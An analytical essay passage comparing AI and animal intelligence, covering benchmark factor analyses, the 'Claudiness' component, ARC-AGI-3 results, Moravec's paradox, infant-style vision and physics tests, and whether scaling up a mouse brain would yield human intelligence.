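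Over many generations, however, culture might increase both. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, natural selection for learning from others also improves the ability to learn alone, because the two rely on many of the same mental processes. An animal that watches its mother open a fruit still has to practise doing it. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on two closely related species in zoos, where living conditions were similar. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. They were also more cautious and better at holding back hasty responses.

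The hypothesis predicts that result, but a comparison of two species can't separate the effect of sociability from the effects of their other differences. Octopuses also pose a problem for the hypothesis. Buskell and Halina point out that they solve problems and recognise individuals, yet often meet other octopuses only to mate. If octopuses became intelligent without much chance to learn from one another, culture can't be the only thing that drives the evolution of flexible minds, even if it explains a good deal about the human mind.

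## Whether AI systems show one general ability or an uneven profile

Researchers can give hundreds of language models the same questions and compare the results. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, and this pattern is stronger than in people or mice. But individual models also have strange gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and still did badly at a set of puzzle games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

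### One factor behind most of the differences

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two early attempts to apply factor analysis to language models' results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models' scores on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Scores on the tasks still correlated at 0.56 on average. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They found that a single factor common to every test accounted for about 66 percent of the variation. The data didn't support a division into the separate abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge.

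*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even larger factor among 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. It accounted for 75 percent of the variation, compared with typically 40 to 60 percent in people. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

Higher correlations between test scores don't make language models more general than people. The models that Burnell and colleagues studied ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while adult human brains differ far less in size. If psychologists tested a group of people aged 4 to 40, the adults would beat the young children at almost everything. The correlations would be much higher than in a group of adults alone, although nobody's abilities would be any broader.

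Many models also come from the same company or learned from much the same text, so 156 models don't provide 156 independent pieces of evidence. The same problem arises in comparing primate species that inherited an ability from a single ancestor.

### The "fall" of the general factor

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asks whether the general factor has changed over time. Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but more than half of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. The main analysis uses five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), simple mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programs (HumanEval) and advanced science (GPQA Diamond). Only 19 models had results on all five.

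One component accounted for 90 percent of the variation among the 19 models, and the five benchmarks had almost equal loadings on it, from 0.44 to 0.46. Part of this shared variation arises because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer subtracted the score predicted by each model's release date, the share fell to 77 percent. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, so release date can't fully explain the pattern.

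The "fall" in the title is a fall in the share of variation on the five benchmarks that one component accounts for. The models' abilities kept rising. This share was 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among those released between April and September 2024. Krakauer thinks that developers first took the same approach, training ever larger networks on more data, and then began to specialise in different ways.

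Each of those periods contains only seven models. A further drop to 64 percent on four of the benchmarks is based on four models released after September 2024, too few for a statistical test. In every analysis that Krakauer could test, a second factor was no larger than chance would produce.

The drop could also have a simpler explanation, which is that some tests had become too easy. Average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two seven-model periods, so some models were approaching full marks on the easier benchmarks. That alone can weaken correlations, as it may in Spearman's law of diminishing returns. The models may also have become more specialised, but the two effects can't be separated using these figures.

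Krakauer also argues that models trade abilities off against one another. After subtracting the general component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, and their average is −0.24. But subtracting a general component makes negative correlations almost inevitable. A model that scores 80 on one test and 90 on another is 5 points below its own average on one and must be 5 points above it on the other. With k tests that have equal loadings and equal leftover variation, the leftover correlations average

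−1 / (k − 1)

For five tests that is −0.25, almost exactly Krakauer's figure, so the average is not evidence that getting better at programming makes a model worse at science.

Models that were unusually good at competition mathematics for their overall level also tended to be unusually good at advanced science, with a correlation of 0.59 after accounting for overall level. The same correlation between simple mathematics and short programs was 0.53. These pairs might reflect two different abilities, or only two levels of difficulty, since models that get almost full marks on the two easier tests can still differ on the two harder ones.

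Krakauer most emphasizes a change in what the general component measures. The component's direction turned by 6.4 degrees when one model, DeepSeek V3, was added to the analysis. This is a very small turn, since the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical.

### "Claudiness"

The general component is smaller when the tests are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers benchmarks created since 2023, including some that require a model to operate a computer, interpret video or run a simulated factory. The largest component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Its weights are all positive, so it still looks like general ability.

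A second component has borderline statistical significance. It is high for models that are good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values are all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, and the five with the lowest all come from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore calls the component "Claudiness". Many scores were missing, and the analysis filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models, which could have exaggerated patterns already in the data.

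Models' rankings on two benchmarks agree only a little more closely when the benchmarks cover the same subject, which is surprising. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks. The median correlation between models' rankings was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for two of different types. How well a model writes programs therefore helps predict how well it does mathematics. But these correlations are partly inflated too, because some benchmarks have scores for models released years apart, and such models would rank in the same order on almost any test.

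### Whether the factor is only size

Kearns argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. The evidence comes from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on subjects such as logic, dates and word order. In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared, and a model's score on that factor rose with its number of parameters.

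But removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Two models with the same number of parameters can still differ in the amount and quality of text they learned from and in how much further training they received, and any of these differences could raise many scores together.

Kearns then added size to the model of the scores and replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. On a standard curve of this kind, an improvement from 89 to 99 percent represents about six times as large a gain in ability as one from 50 to 60. Three factors, with 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation, replaced the dominant one. Kearns attributes this to separating size from ability, but the curve gave almost the same result without size (41, 37 and 14 percent). The factor seems to have split because the curve changed the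 spacing of the scores.

The same problem arose with generality scores, where stretching the difficulty scale could change the sign of a correlation. A set of models can appear to have one ability or three depending on how much better a score of 99 percent is than a score of 89 percent, and the benchmarks alone don't determine that.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI suggests two possible reasons why one component is so large. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

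Suppose there are four skills, and each rises by one point for every million dollars spent on it. Three developers have budgets of 4, 8 and 12 million dollars and divide them equally among the skills. Their models score 1, 2 and 3 on every skill. The skill scores correlate perfectly across the three models, although improving one skill doesn't raise the others.

If the correlation between skills is contingent, meaning that it reflects what developers chose to build, then generality and raw intelligence can vary independently. A developer could put all its resources into mathematics and get a narrow system that solves very hard problems, or spread them across many skills and get a broad system that solves only easy ones. If the correlation is deep, developers have much less choice, because training that makes a model better at mathematics also makes it better at law and programming.

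Past AI systems include examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo's skill at Go didn't extend to anything else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer work and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material is also some evidence for that view, although training on one kind of task could still help with others.

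### Ten abilities, scored separately

Some researchers look at what each model can and can't do, instead of how models differ. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as an educated adult's. They score ten abilities, each worth 10 percentage points, taken from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed through a century of factor analysis. A score of 100 percent counts as AGI.

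| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged", with very strong areas alongside very weak ones. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories, which includes keeping to a user's correction in later conversations and recalling the gist of a story. In August 2026 their project website still gave scores for only these two models, so the table can't show how jagged newer models are.

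A profile is jagged only relative to some standard. The standard here is an educated adult, who by definition scores 10 in every area. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object to that choice. Scores are also capped at 10, so a model that does mathematics far better than the adult scores the same as one that only matches them. Without the cap, the chart would have higher peaks and look even more jagged.

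Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten scores rose and three stayed the same. The rises are consistent with a general ability that improves many skills at once. They also show that weak areas can improve, since reasoning about new problems went from 0 to 7 and hearing from 0 to 6. But the score for storing memories stayed at zero even though the total doubled.

Whether this gap makes GPT-5 less general depends on the difficulty scale, as with the mouse that can't read a street sign. Children store memories without effort, but a language model's parameters usually stay the same after training, so lasting memory may require a different design or extra software.

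Knowledge can be uneven as well. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded on its test of factual knowledge, but it was more prone than other leading models to hallucinate, or make up answers.

### Failing at different parts of the same task

Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor in the benchmark scores, but also gave ten models three tests psychologists use to examine basic mental abilities. In one, the test-taker searches a set of boxes for a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. Opening a box that can no longer contain the token counts as an error.

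The researchers gave each model a full history of its moves, so it didn't have to remember them, but several still scored almost zero on the hard version with pictures. Adding text that described the same situation raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. People who saw pictures without the history scored 0.96 on the easy version and 0.88 on the hard one. They mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, whereas the models often failed to use that information even though they had it.

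Another test used Raven's matrices. People solved about 81 percent of the picture puzzles in an earlier study but only 43 or 44 percent of a set made of letters and symbols. The two sets contained different problems, so the size of the gap between the scores means little, but the models showed the opposite pattern and did better with text than with pictures. The best models matched or exceeded people on the symbolic puzzles.

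Across all the tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had trouble with the same versions as people. For the other eight models, the correlation between human and model difficulty was close to zero or negative. Except in the earlier study, the human results come from only 9 to 11 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a difficulty scale based on human mistakes would put many of these tasks in the wrong order for most of the models.

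The three tests also provide mixed evidence for a general factor. Models' combined scores on them correlated at 0.86 with their averages on ordinary benchmarks, but their scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with those averages at only 0.09. With so few models, the true value of the second correlation could be fairly high or even negative. If it really is near zero, ordinary benchmarks don't measure an ability that psychologists have long treated as central to human intelligence.

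### How both findings can be true

Models can differ along a single dimension and all have the same uneven profile. The table gives invented scores, out of 100, for four models and one person.

| | Knowledge | Coding | Mathematics | Reading pictures | Remembering last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Model B | 50 | 45 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Model C | 70 | 65 | 60 | 15 | 0 |
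| Model D | 90 | 85 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Person | 60 | 50 | 45 | 90 | 90 |

Among the four models, any two of the first four abilities correlate perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the variation. Each step from A to D could represent a larger network and more training. But every model is much worse at reading pictures than at anything else except remembering last week, and the gap between its scores for knowledge and reading pictures grows from 25 points in model A to 70 in model D. A general factor can therefore be as strong as possible while the models become more uneven.

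The last column does not affect the factor analysis, because all four models score zero on it. This method cannot detect a gap that every model shares, just as it could not detect an inability to find the way home when everyone failed that test.

The correlation between knowledge and reading pictures is 1 among the models alone, but it falls to 0.16 among all five test-takers, including the person. The factor studies compare models only with other models, so they can't show whether abilities that rise together in models also do so across a wider range of minds.

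The choice of benchmarks can also make models seem more uneven than they are. Epoch AI suspects that tests attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so people who follow news about such tests may overestimate the unevenness. Reading only the factor studies may lead to the opposite mistake.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. People with no previous knowledge solved all 135 environments, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1 percent.

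The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level that an AI completes, it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25 percent, and if it needs 100 it gets 1 percent. An AI that completed every level but used 26 percent more actions than the human standard would score about 63 percent. Most of the ten people would fall short of 100 percent too.

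| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Official |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's settings |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Adapted to OpenAI's system |

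The gap that every leading model had on ARC-AGI-3 in March had largely closed six months later. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5, released in April, still scored only 0.43 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent by 3 September.

Some of the gap arose because ARC Prize's set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, so the model had to start again at every move. The score rose to 38.3 percent with settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI describes the gain as a tripling, which implies a starting score nearer 13 percent than 7.8. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they were available to every customer and were not designed for the benchmark.

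GPT-6 Astra's two scores also came from different set-ups (EconoTimes, 2026). The official version let the model carry forward notes it had chosen to keep. An uneven profile can therefore come partly from the software around a model. A person who had to play chess without remembering the reasons for any earlier move would also seem to have an odd gap in ability.

### What the improvement was made of

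ARC Prize attributes Claude Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning, which would favour the deep explanation. The model translated some puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. If better reasoning explains the result, Opus 5 should also have improved at other unfamiliar games.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning created. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

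Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Ning thinks the pattern fits that explanation, but no one can tell from Witness what data Anthropic used. One private benchmark is also weak evidence against a general improvement, though it does suggest that some of the gain was specific to a type of game, as the contingent explanation would predict.

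Epoch AI proposes a better test, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, keep it out of the training data and see whether scores on it still rise with general ability. But outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what its training data contain.

### A specialist and a generalist on the same games

In March, ARC Prize and researchers at Duke University tested how specialised help affects a general model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-built harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions, with strategies designed for a known game. The model scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one with the same harness.

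The language model was the same in both games, so the difference came from what people had built around it. They had raised its performance on one task without making it more general, much as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess. A system that scored 97.1 percent could evidently read the game's display and send it commands, so problems with either don't explain the low scores. The system lacked a way to work out a new game for itself.

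GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a set of games that ARC Prize had not made public, without strategies written for particular games. The specialist scored 97.1 percent, but on only one game, which its designers knew. For a company that needs to play only that game, the specialist could still be the better choice, especially as the Astra test cost about $26,000.

Specialisation is easy to see in the harness because the special strategies are in separate software. Training can put those strategies inside the model, where they are much harder to distinguish from a general ability. A model trained on thousands of types of puzzle might be close to the bundle of a thousand small programs. It would do well on most puzzles people gave it, and its scores would all rise with each new version. Only a sufficiently unfamiliar puzzle would show whether it could learn a new type without being trained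 on it.

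## Whether AI acquired breadth and intelligence in a different order from animals

Animals fed, navigated and avoided predators for hundreds of millions of years before humans developed algebra. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion when no machine could have walked into the room and sat down at the board. This suggests that evolution produced breadth first and intelligence later, while AI researchers did the reverse. If so, the two properties can at least develop separately, and a mouse may be a better model for AI than a chess program.

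Evolution started with breadth because every ancestor of a living mouse had to manage all the tasks that reproduction required, whereas people supplied Deep Blue's electricity, so it could specialise in chess. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that the animals in one generation perform many billions of steps of learning, but what they learned is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits remains. A developer can copy a trained network with all its skills, so expertise as specialised as Go can build up much more easily in software than in genes.

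Most of the major changes in animals' nervous systems seem to have raised breadth and raw intelligence together, so the two didn't develop in separate stages. But no known animal was excellent at hard problems and incapable of nearly everything else, as Deep Blue was.

### From Deep Blue to MuZero

The game-playing programs are the best evidence that AI started with narrow skill.

| System | Games | What people supplied |
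|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Chess | The rules and much hand-written chess knowledge |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | The rules and records of human games |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) | The rules |
| MuZero (2019) | The same three and 57 Atari games | Results and scores, but no rules for planning ahead |

AlphaZero, from DeepMind, began with random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself. Its successor, MuZero, also had to learn what its moves would lead to. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record for average performance on Atari games.

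The training method went from handling one game to three and then to sixty, but the trained programs remained almost as narrow as before because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. A MuZero network that had mastered Go could not play chess or even noughts and crosses.

MuZero's method covered twenty times as many games as AlphaZero's and played Go about equally well, so if we compare the finished players, breadth grew while raw intelligence stayed the same. But MuZero learned games without being given their rules, which is harder, so anyone who judges a method by how it learns, as Chollet does, would say that intelligence increased too.

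The General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s, fits the claim badly. It kept its search method separate from the description of the problem, so it could work on both logic proofs and puzzles, though it could solve only easy examples of either. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that AI researchers have pursued generality since that program. AI therefore had a weak generalist of a sort almost forty years before Deep Blue, although its range was tiny compared with a mouse's.

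The two histories also differ in kind. A mouse descends from earlier animals that each had to survive and reproduce, whereas the developers of today's chatbots didn't build on Deep Blue but started again with different methods. The dates of AI's achievements show what people managed to build first, but not that one kind of system grew into another or that a broad system needed a narrow one before it.

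### Breadth first, within text

Language models developed in an order closer to that of animals, with breadth first. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, summarise, answer trivia questions and write verse after learning only to predict text. But it was bad at fairly easy problems. Even when given worked examples, it got only about 29 percent of two-digit by two-digit multiplications right.

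Much of the later gain on hard problems came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear example in January 2025. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had learned from text, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's success rate on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. The model could already write about almost any subject, so this training mostly added depth.

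The order isn't strict for AI either. Larger networks trained on more text could solve harder problems even before developers used much reinforcement learning, so breadth and intelligence also grew together. These models were broad only in what they could do with text. GPT-3 could describe how to get out of a locked room but had no way to try the door. Cubefox treats the physical world as the widest domain, and by that standard GPT-3 lacked the kind of breadth that animals acquired first.

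A developer could in principle have trained a network only on mathematics first and added other subjects later. But starting with breadth was more practical, because ordinary text is plentiful and covers many subjects, while problems with answers that a computer can check are scarcer. Language models may therefore have followed the same order as animals because of the data available, rather than because minds must develop that way.

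### Specialists that descend from generalists

Animals have also evolved from broad to narrow. The giant panda descends from bears with a varied diet and now eats almost only bamboo. *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives inside crabs, descends from ordinary barnacles that had to find a place to settle and catch their own food. It starts life as a free-swimming larva with limbs and an eye, but the adult female loses both and grows through the crab's body like a root.

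These cases are consistent with the claim that breadth came first, and *Sacculina* supports it, since the specialist came later. But they show that evolution doesn't always add intelligence to a broad set of abilities. When a host or a steady supply of bamboo meets most of an animal's needs, selection can remove abilities as well as add them.

An animal can have a specialised body without having a specialised mind. *If Anyone Builds It* compares a peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles an hour, with a sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface. Each would die in the other's environment, while people have built machines that take them faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale. The comparison shows how far human learning can extend our species' range, but it doesn't show that the falcon's mind is narrow, just as a bat's sonar doesn't show that the bat's mind is narrow.

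### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that computers could easily reach adult standards on intelligence tests or at draughts, but were difficult or impossible to give a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists grasping an object, socialising and recognising emotions among the tasks that are hard for computers and easy for people.

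Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and selection has made these abilities so efficient that people don't notice the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, so human brains do it slowly and with effort. Engineers must build both from scratch. The effort a person feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a task takes.

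The skills that evolved earliest have not always been the last that machines acquired. Recognising objects by sight is far older than language, but by 2015 neural networks made fewer errors than a trained person on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Language is perhaps a few hundred thousand years old, yet computers remained poor at it until long after they had mastered chess.

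Another explanation is that machines learn quickly wherever people can supply examples and check answers. Millions of pages explain algebra step by step, but hardly anyone writes down that a cup still exists when it is behind a box, because every reader knows. If so, suitable training material should remove the weakness, even if the skill evolved long ago.

People may also mostly remember the cases that fit the paradox. Adding small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and predicting next month's weather is hard for both, so neither makes an interesting example. Nobody has drawn a fair sample of tasks and measured whether the tasks people find easy are harder for machines on average.

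### Core knowledge

Psychologists use "core knowledge" for what very young children understand about objects, space, numbers and other people. By three or four months, infants show signs that they expect a hidden object to go on existing. According to *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025), this knowledge appears too early to come from language, and its absence from AI may explain both Moravec's paradox and AI's unreliability in unfamiliar conditions. But a machine might still be able to learn from text or pictures what children learn without language.

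Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 models that accept both images and text. They wrote 1,503 questions on twelve abilities, which they arranged in the order that children develop them according to Jean Piaget's theory. In one type of question, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The table gives some of the scores in percent, with earlier-developing abilities nearer the top.

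| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Seeing past changes in appearance | 91 | 81 | 88 |
| Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Working out what others can see | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Understanding what others want | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 78 | 85 |
| Using tools | 92 | 97 | 98 |

The models did worst on some of the abilities that children acquire early, and matched or beat people on some that come later. On seven of the nine early abilities, performance improved significantly less with model size than it did on the late ones, and larger models were worse than smaller ones at working out what others can see.

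Li and colleagues checked whether models understood the questions they got right by making altered versions of 45 items, keeping the question but changing the picture so that the opposite answer was correct. A model might answer that a bridge keeps the same width into the distance because bridges usually do, and then give the same answer when the bridge in the picture really narrows. Many models did well on one version and worse than chance on the other. Almost none did equally well on both, and GPT-4o was among those that seemed to rely on shortcuts.

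These results fit Moravec's paradox, though less neatly than the averages suggest. The models were nearly as good as people at recognizing that an object is the same when its appearance changes, an ability that children develop early. Children also don't develop abilities in the order they evolved. Tool use comes late in this scheme, but mice learn about hidden food without using tools, while some birds do both. Explaining the relevant concept in the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6 percent, so the models had some knowledge that they didn't use without the explanation.

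All of these models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones did poorly on a different test in January 2026. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 388 visual questions that need little language, such as following one line through a tangle or counting stacked blocks when some are out of sight. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 percent, and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 percent. The adults made no mistakes counting blocks, while the best model was right about a fifth of the time.

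The comparison with children comes from a separate set of only 20 questions, which 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 answered at one school. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. Each question is worth five points, so that gap is about four questions.

Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn pictures into words and lose detail. A person can follow a line by eye, while a model describes it as a series of turns and may switch to another line at a crossing. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but smaller gap in simple visual tasks, where children aged six to seven averaged 95.3 and GPT-5 averaged 67.3.

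By July, Kimi (2026), the model service of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reported much higher scores on the BabyVision questions, with 90.5 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 88.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores aren't directly comparable with 49.7 because the models could write and run Python programs, which might enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel. According to the same source, using Python doubled Fable 5's score on ZeroBench, another set of hard visual questions, from 23 percent to 46.

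Whether the programs count as part of the model's ability depends on the question. A system that writes its own program for following a line can do the task, so its range has grown, but it may not see as a child does. On Moonshot's internal test of basic perception, the best of five models scored 59.7 percent, though this is hard to interpret without a human score.

Other tests make the order look less strange. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The models did well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics, but all of them were close to chance at recognising a rotated shape. But larger and better models were more like children in which of the six tasks were hard for them. In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's beliefs, the smallest models made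 errors like those of less able children, who were often younger, and larger models made errors like those of more able children.

A model's development only partly resembles a child's, even within social reasoning. *CogToM* (2026) reports that many models came close to people on kinds of emotional understanding that children master late, yet failed the most elementary questions about what someone prefers to sense. Even the strongest models did unusually badly on questions about whether a person can know something they haven't seen.

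### Physics from video

Animals don't learn about hidden objects from text, so models that learn from video might be a fairer test. The IntPhys 2 benchmark contains scenes in which objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as passing through a solid obstacle. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tried to tell the two kinds of scene apart using the internal activity of several video models, and was right about 55 to 68 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The models did much better on an earlier version of the benchmark with simpler scenes.

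*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) obtained about 58 percent with V-JEPA2-G, a model from Meta that learns by predicting missing parts of videos. The same kind of measurement identified which of four visual styles a clip had with about 98 percent accuracy. The two figures aren't directly comparable as measures of knowledge, and a simple measurement can miss information a network has learned. Still, training on a great deal of video has not reliably given these models the abilities infants show in their first year.

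If the cause is a lack of suitable examples, supplying them should help. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) offers a large collection of three-dimensional scenes for this purpose, based on experiments from developmental psychology. A model would also have to succeed on unfamiliar scenes to show understanding, since it could learn the tests one at a time.

### Robots

Robotics is the most direct test of Moravec's paradox. At the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, held in a simulated house, entrants had to control a two-armed robot through 50 jobs, such as picking up rubbish and putting away decorations. The winning system scored 26 percent, even with partial credit for unfinished jobs. Given how fast the BabyVision scores changed, a score from late 2025 may be a poor guide to the robots of late 2026.

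Robots have found walking easier than housework. In 2022 Swiss researchers described a four-legged robot that completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people. Practice explains the difference better than evolutionary age does, because a simulated robot can fall over millions of times without damage, while crumpled cloth and slippery dishes are hard to simulate accurately. Animals walked on land long before any had hands like a primate's, so if older skills were harder for robots, walking would be harder than housework.

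*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* gives two reasons why weak physical skill may not matter much. A mind could be intelligent without knowing anything about the physical world, and a system could in theory acquire physical intuition without a body, though a body would make this much easier. The first reason is plausible for raw intelligence, since a model can prove theorems without being able to handle a cup, but it is much weaker for generality if handling a cup counts as an easy task.

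### Scaling up a mouse

From the order in which animals acquired breadth and intelligence, Cubefox predicts that if engineers could build an artificial mouse, they could scale it up to human intelligence and beyond with little further invention. Cubefox reasons that a mouse's brain doesn't seem to work very differently from a human's and is mainly smaller, like a small language model with the same design as a large one.

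A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a mouse brain about 71 million, a ratio of some 1,200 to 1. The ratio is similar for the cerebral cortex alone, which has roughly 16 billion neurons in humans and 14 million in mice. These counts come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who dissolve brain tissue into an even suspension and count the cell nuclei in samples of it.

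Other evidence suggests that one general design can do many jobs. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex repeats the same basic circuit, and that an area's function depends mostly on its connections. Later experimenters redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, and the animals treated the signals as sight. If the same tissue can learn either to hear or to see, a larger amount of it might also learn abstract skills such as algebra.

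But the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. African elephants have about 257 billion, three times the human total, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for controlling movement. Humans have far more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, but one count gives the long-finned pilot whale about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human number. Pilot whales may be more intelligent than people realise, because without hands they have fewer ways to show it. Even so, if intelligence depended only on the number of cortical neurons, that count would make them more intelligent than humans.

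Mouse and human brains differ in design too. A 2019 comparison of their cortical cells found that most cell types had a counterpart in the other species, but the counterparts had many differences in proportions, shape and gene activity. Many neuroscientists also find no clear equivalent in rodents for some areas at the front of the primate brain that are important for planning. Barron and colleagues treat the human brain's ability to change how it works as a new kind of design, which size alone wouldn't supply.

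Nobody knows which of these differences matter. Some may be adjustments that a large brain needs to fit inside a skull, and a computer could do without them. Rodents' neurons get larger as their number increases, so Herculano-Houzel estimates that a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh about 35 kilograms.

Chimpanzees are a closer comparison, but an inconclusive one. *General intelligence* points out that human brains are only about three times as large as theirs, yet people can learn far more fields. Either extra size has very large effects beyond some point, or something else changed. Language and culture are obvious candidates, and a scaled-up mouse would start without them.

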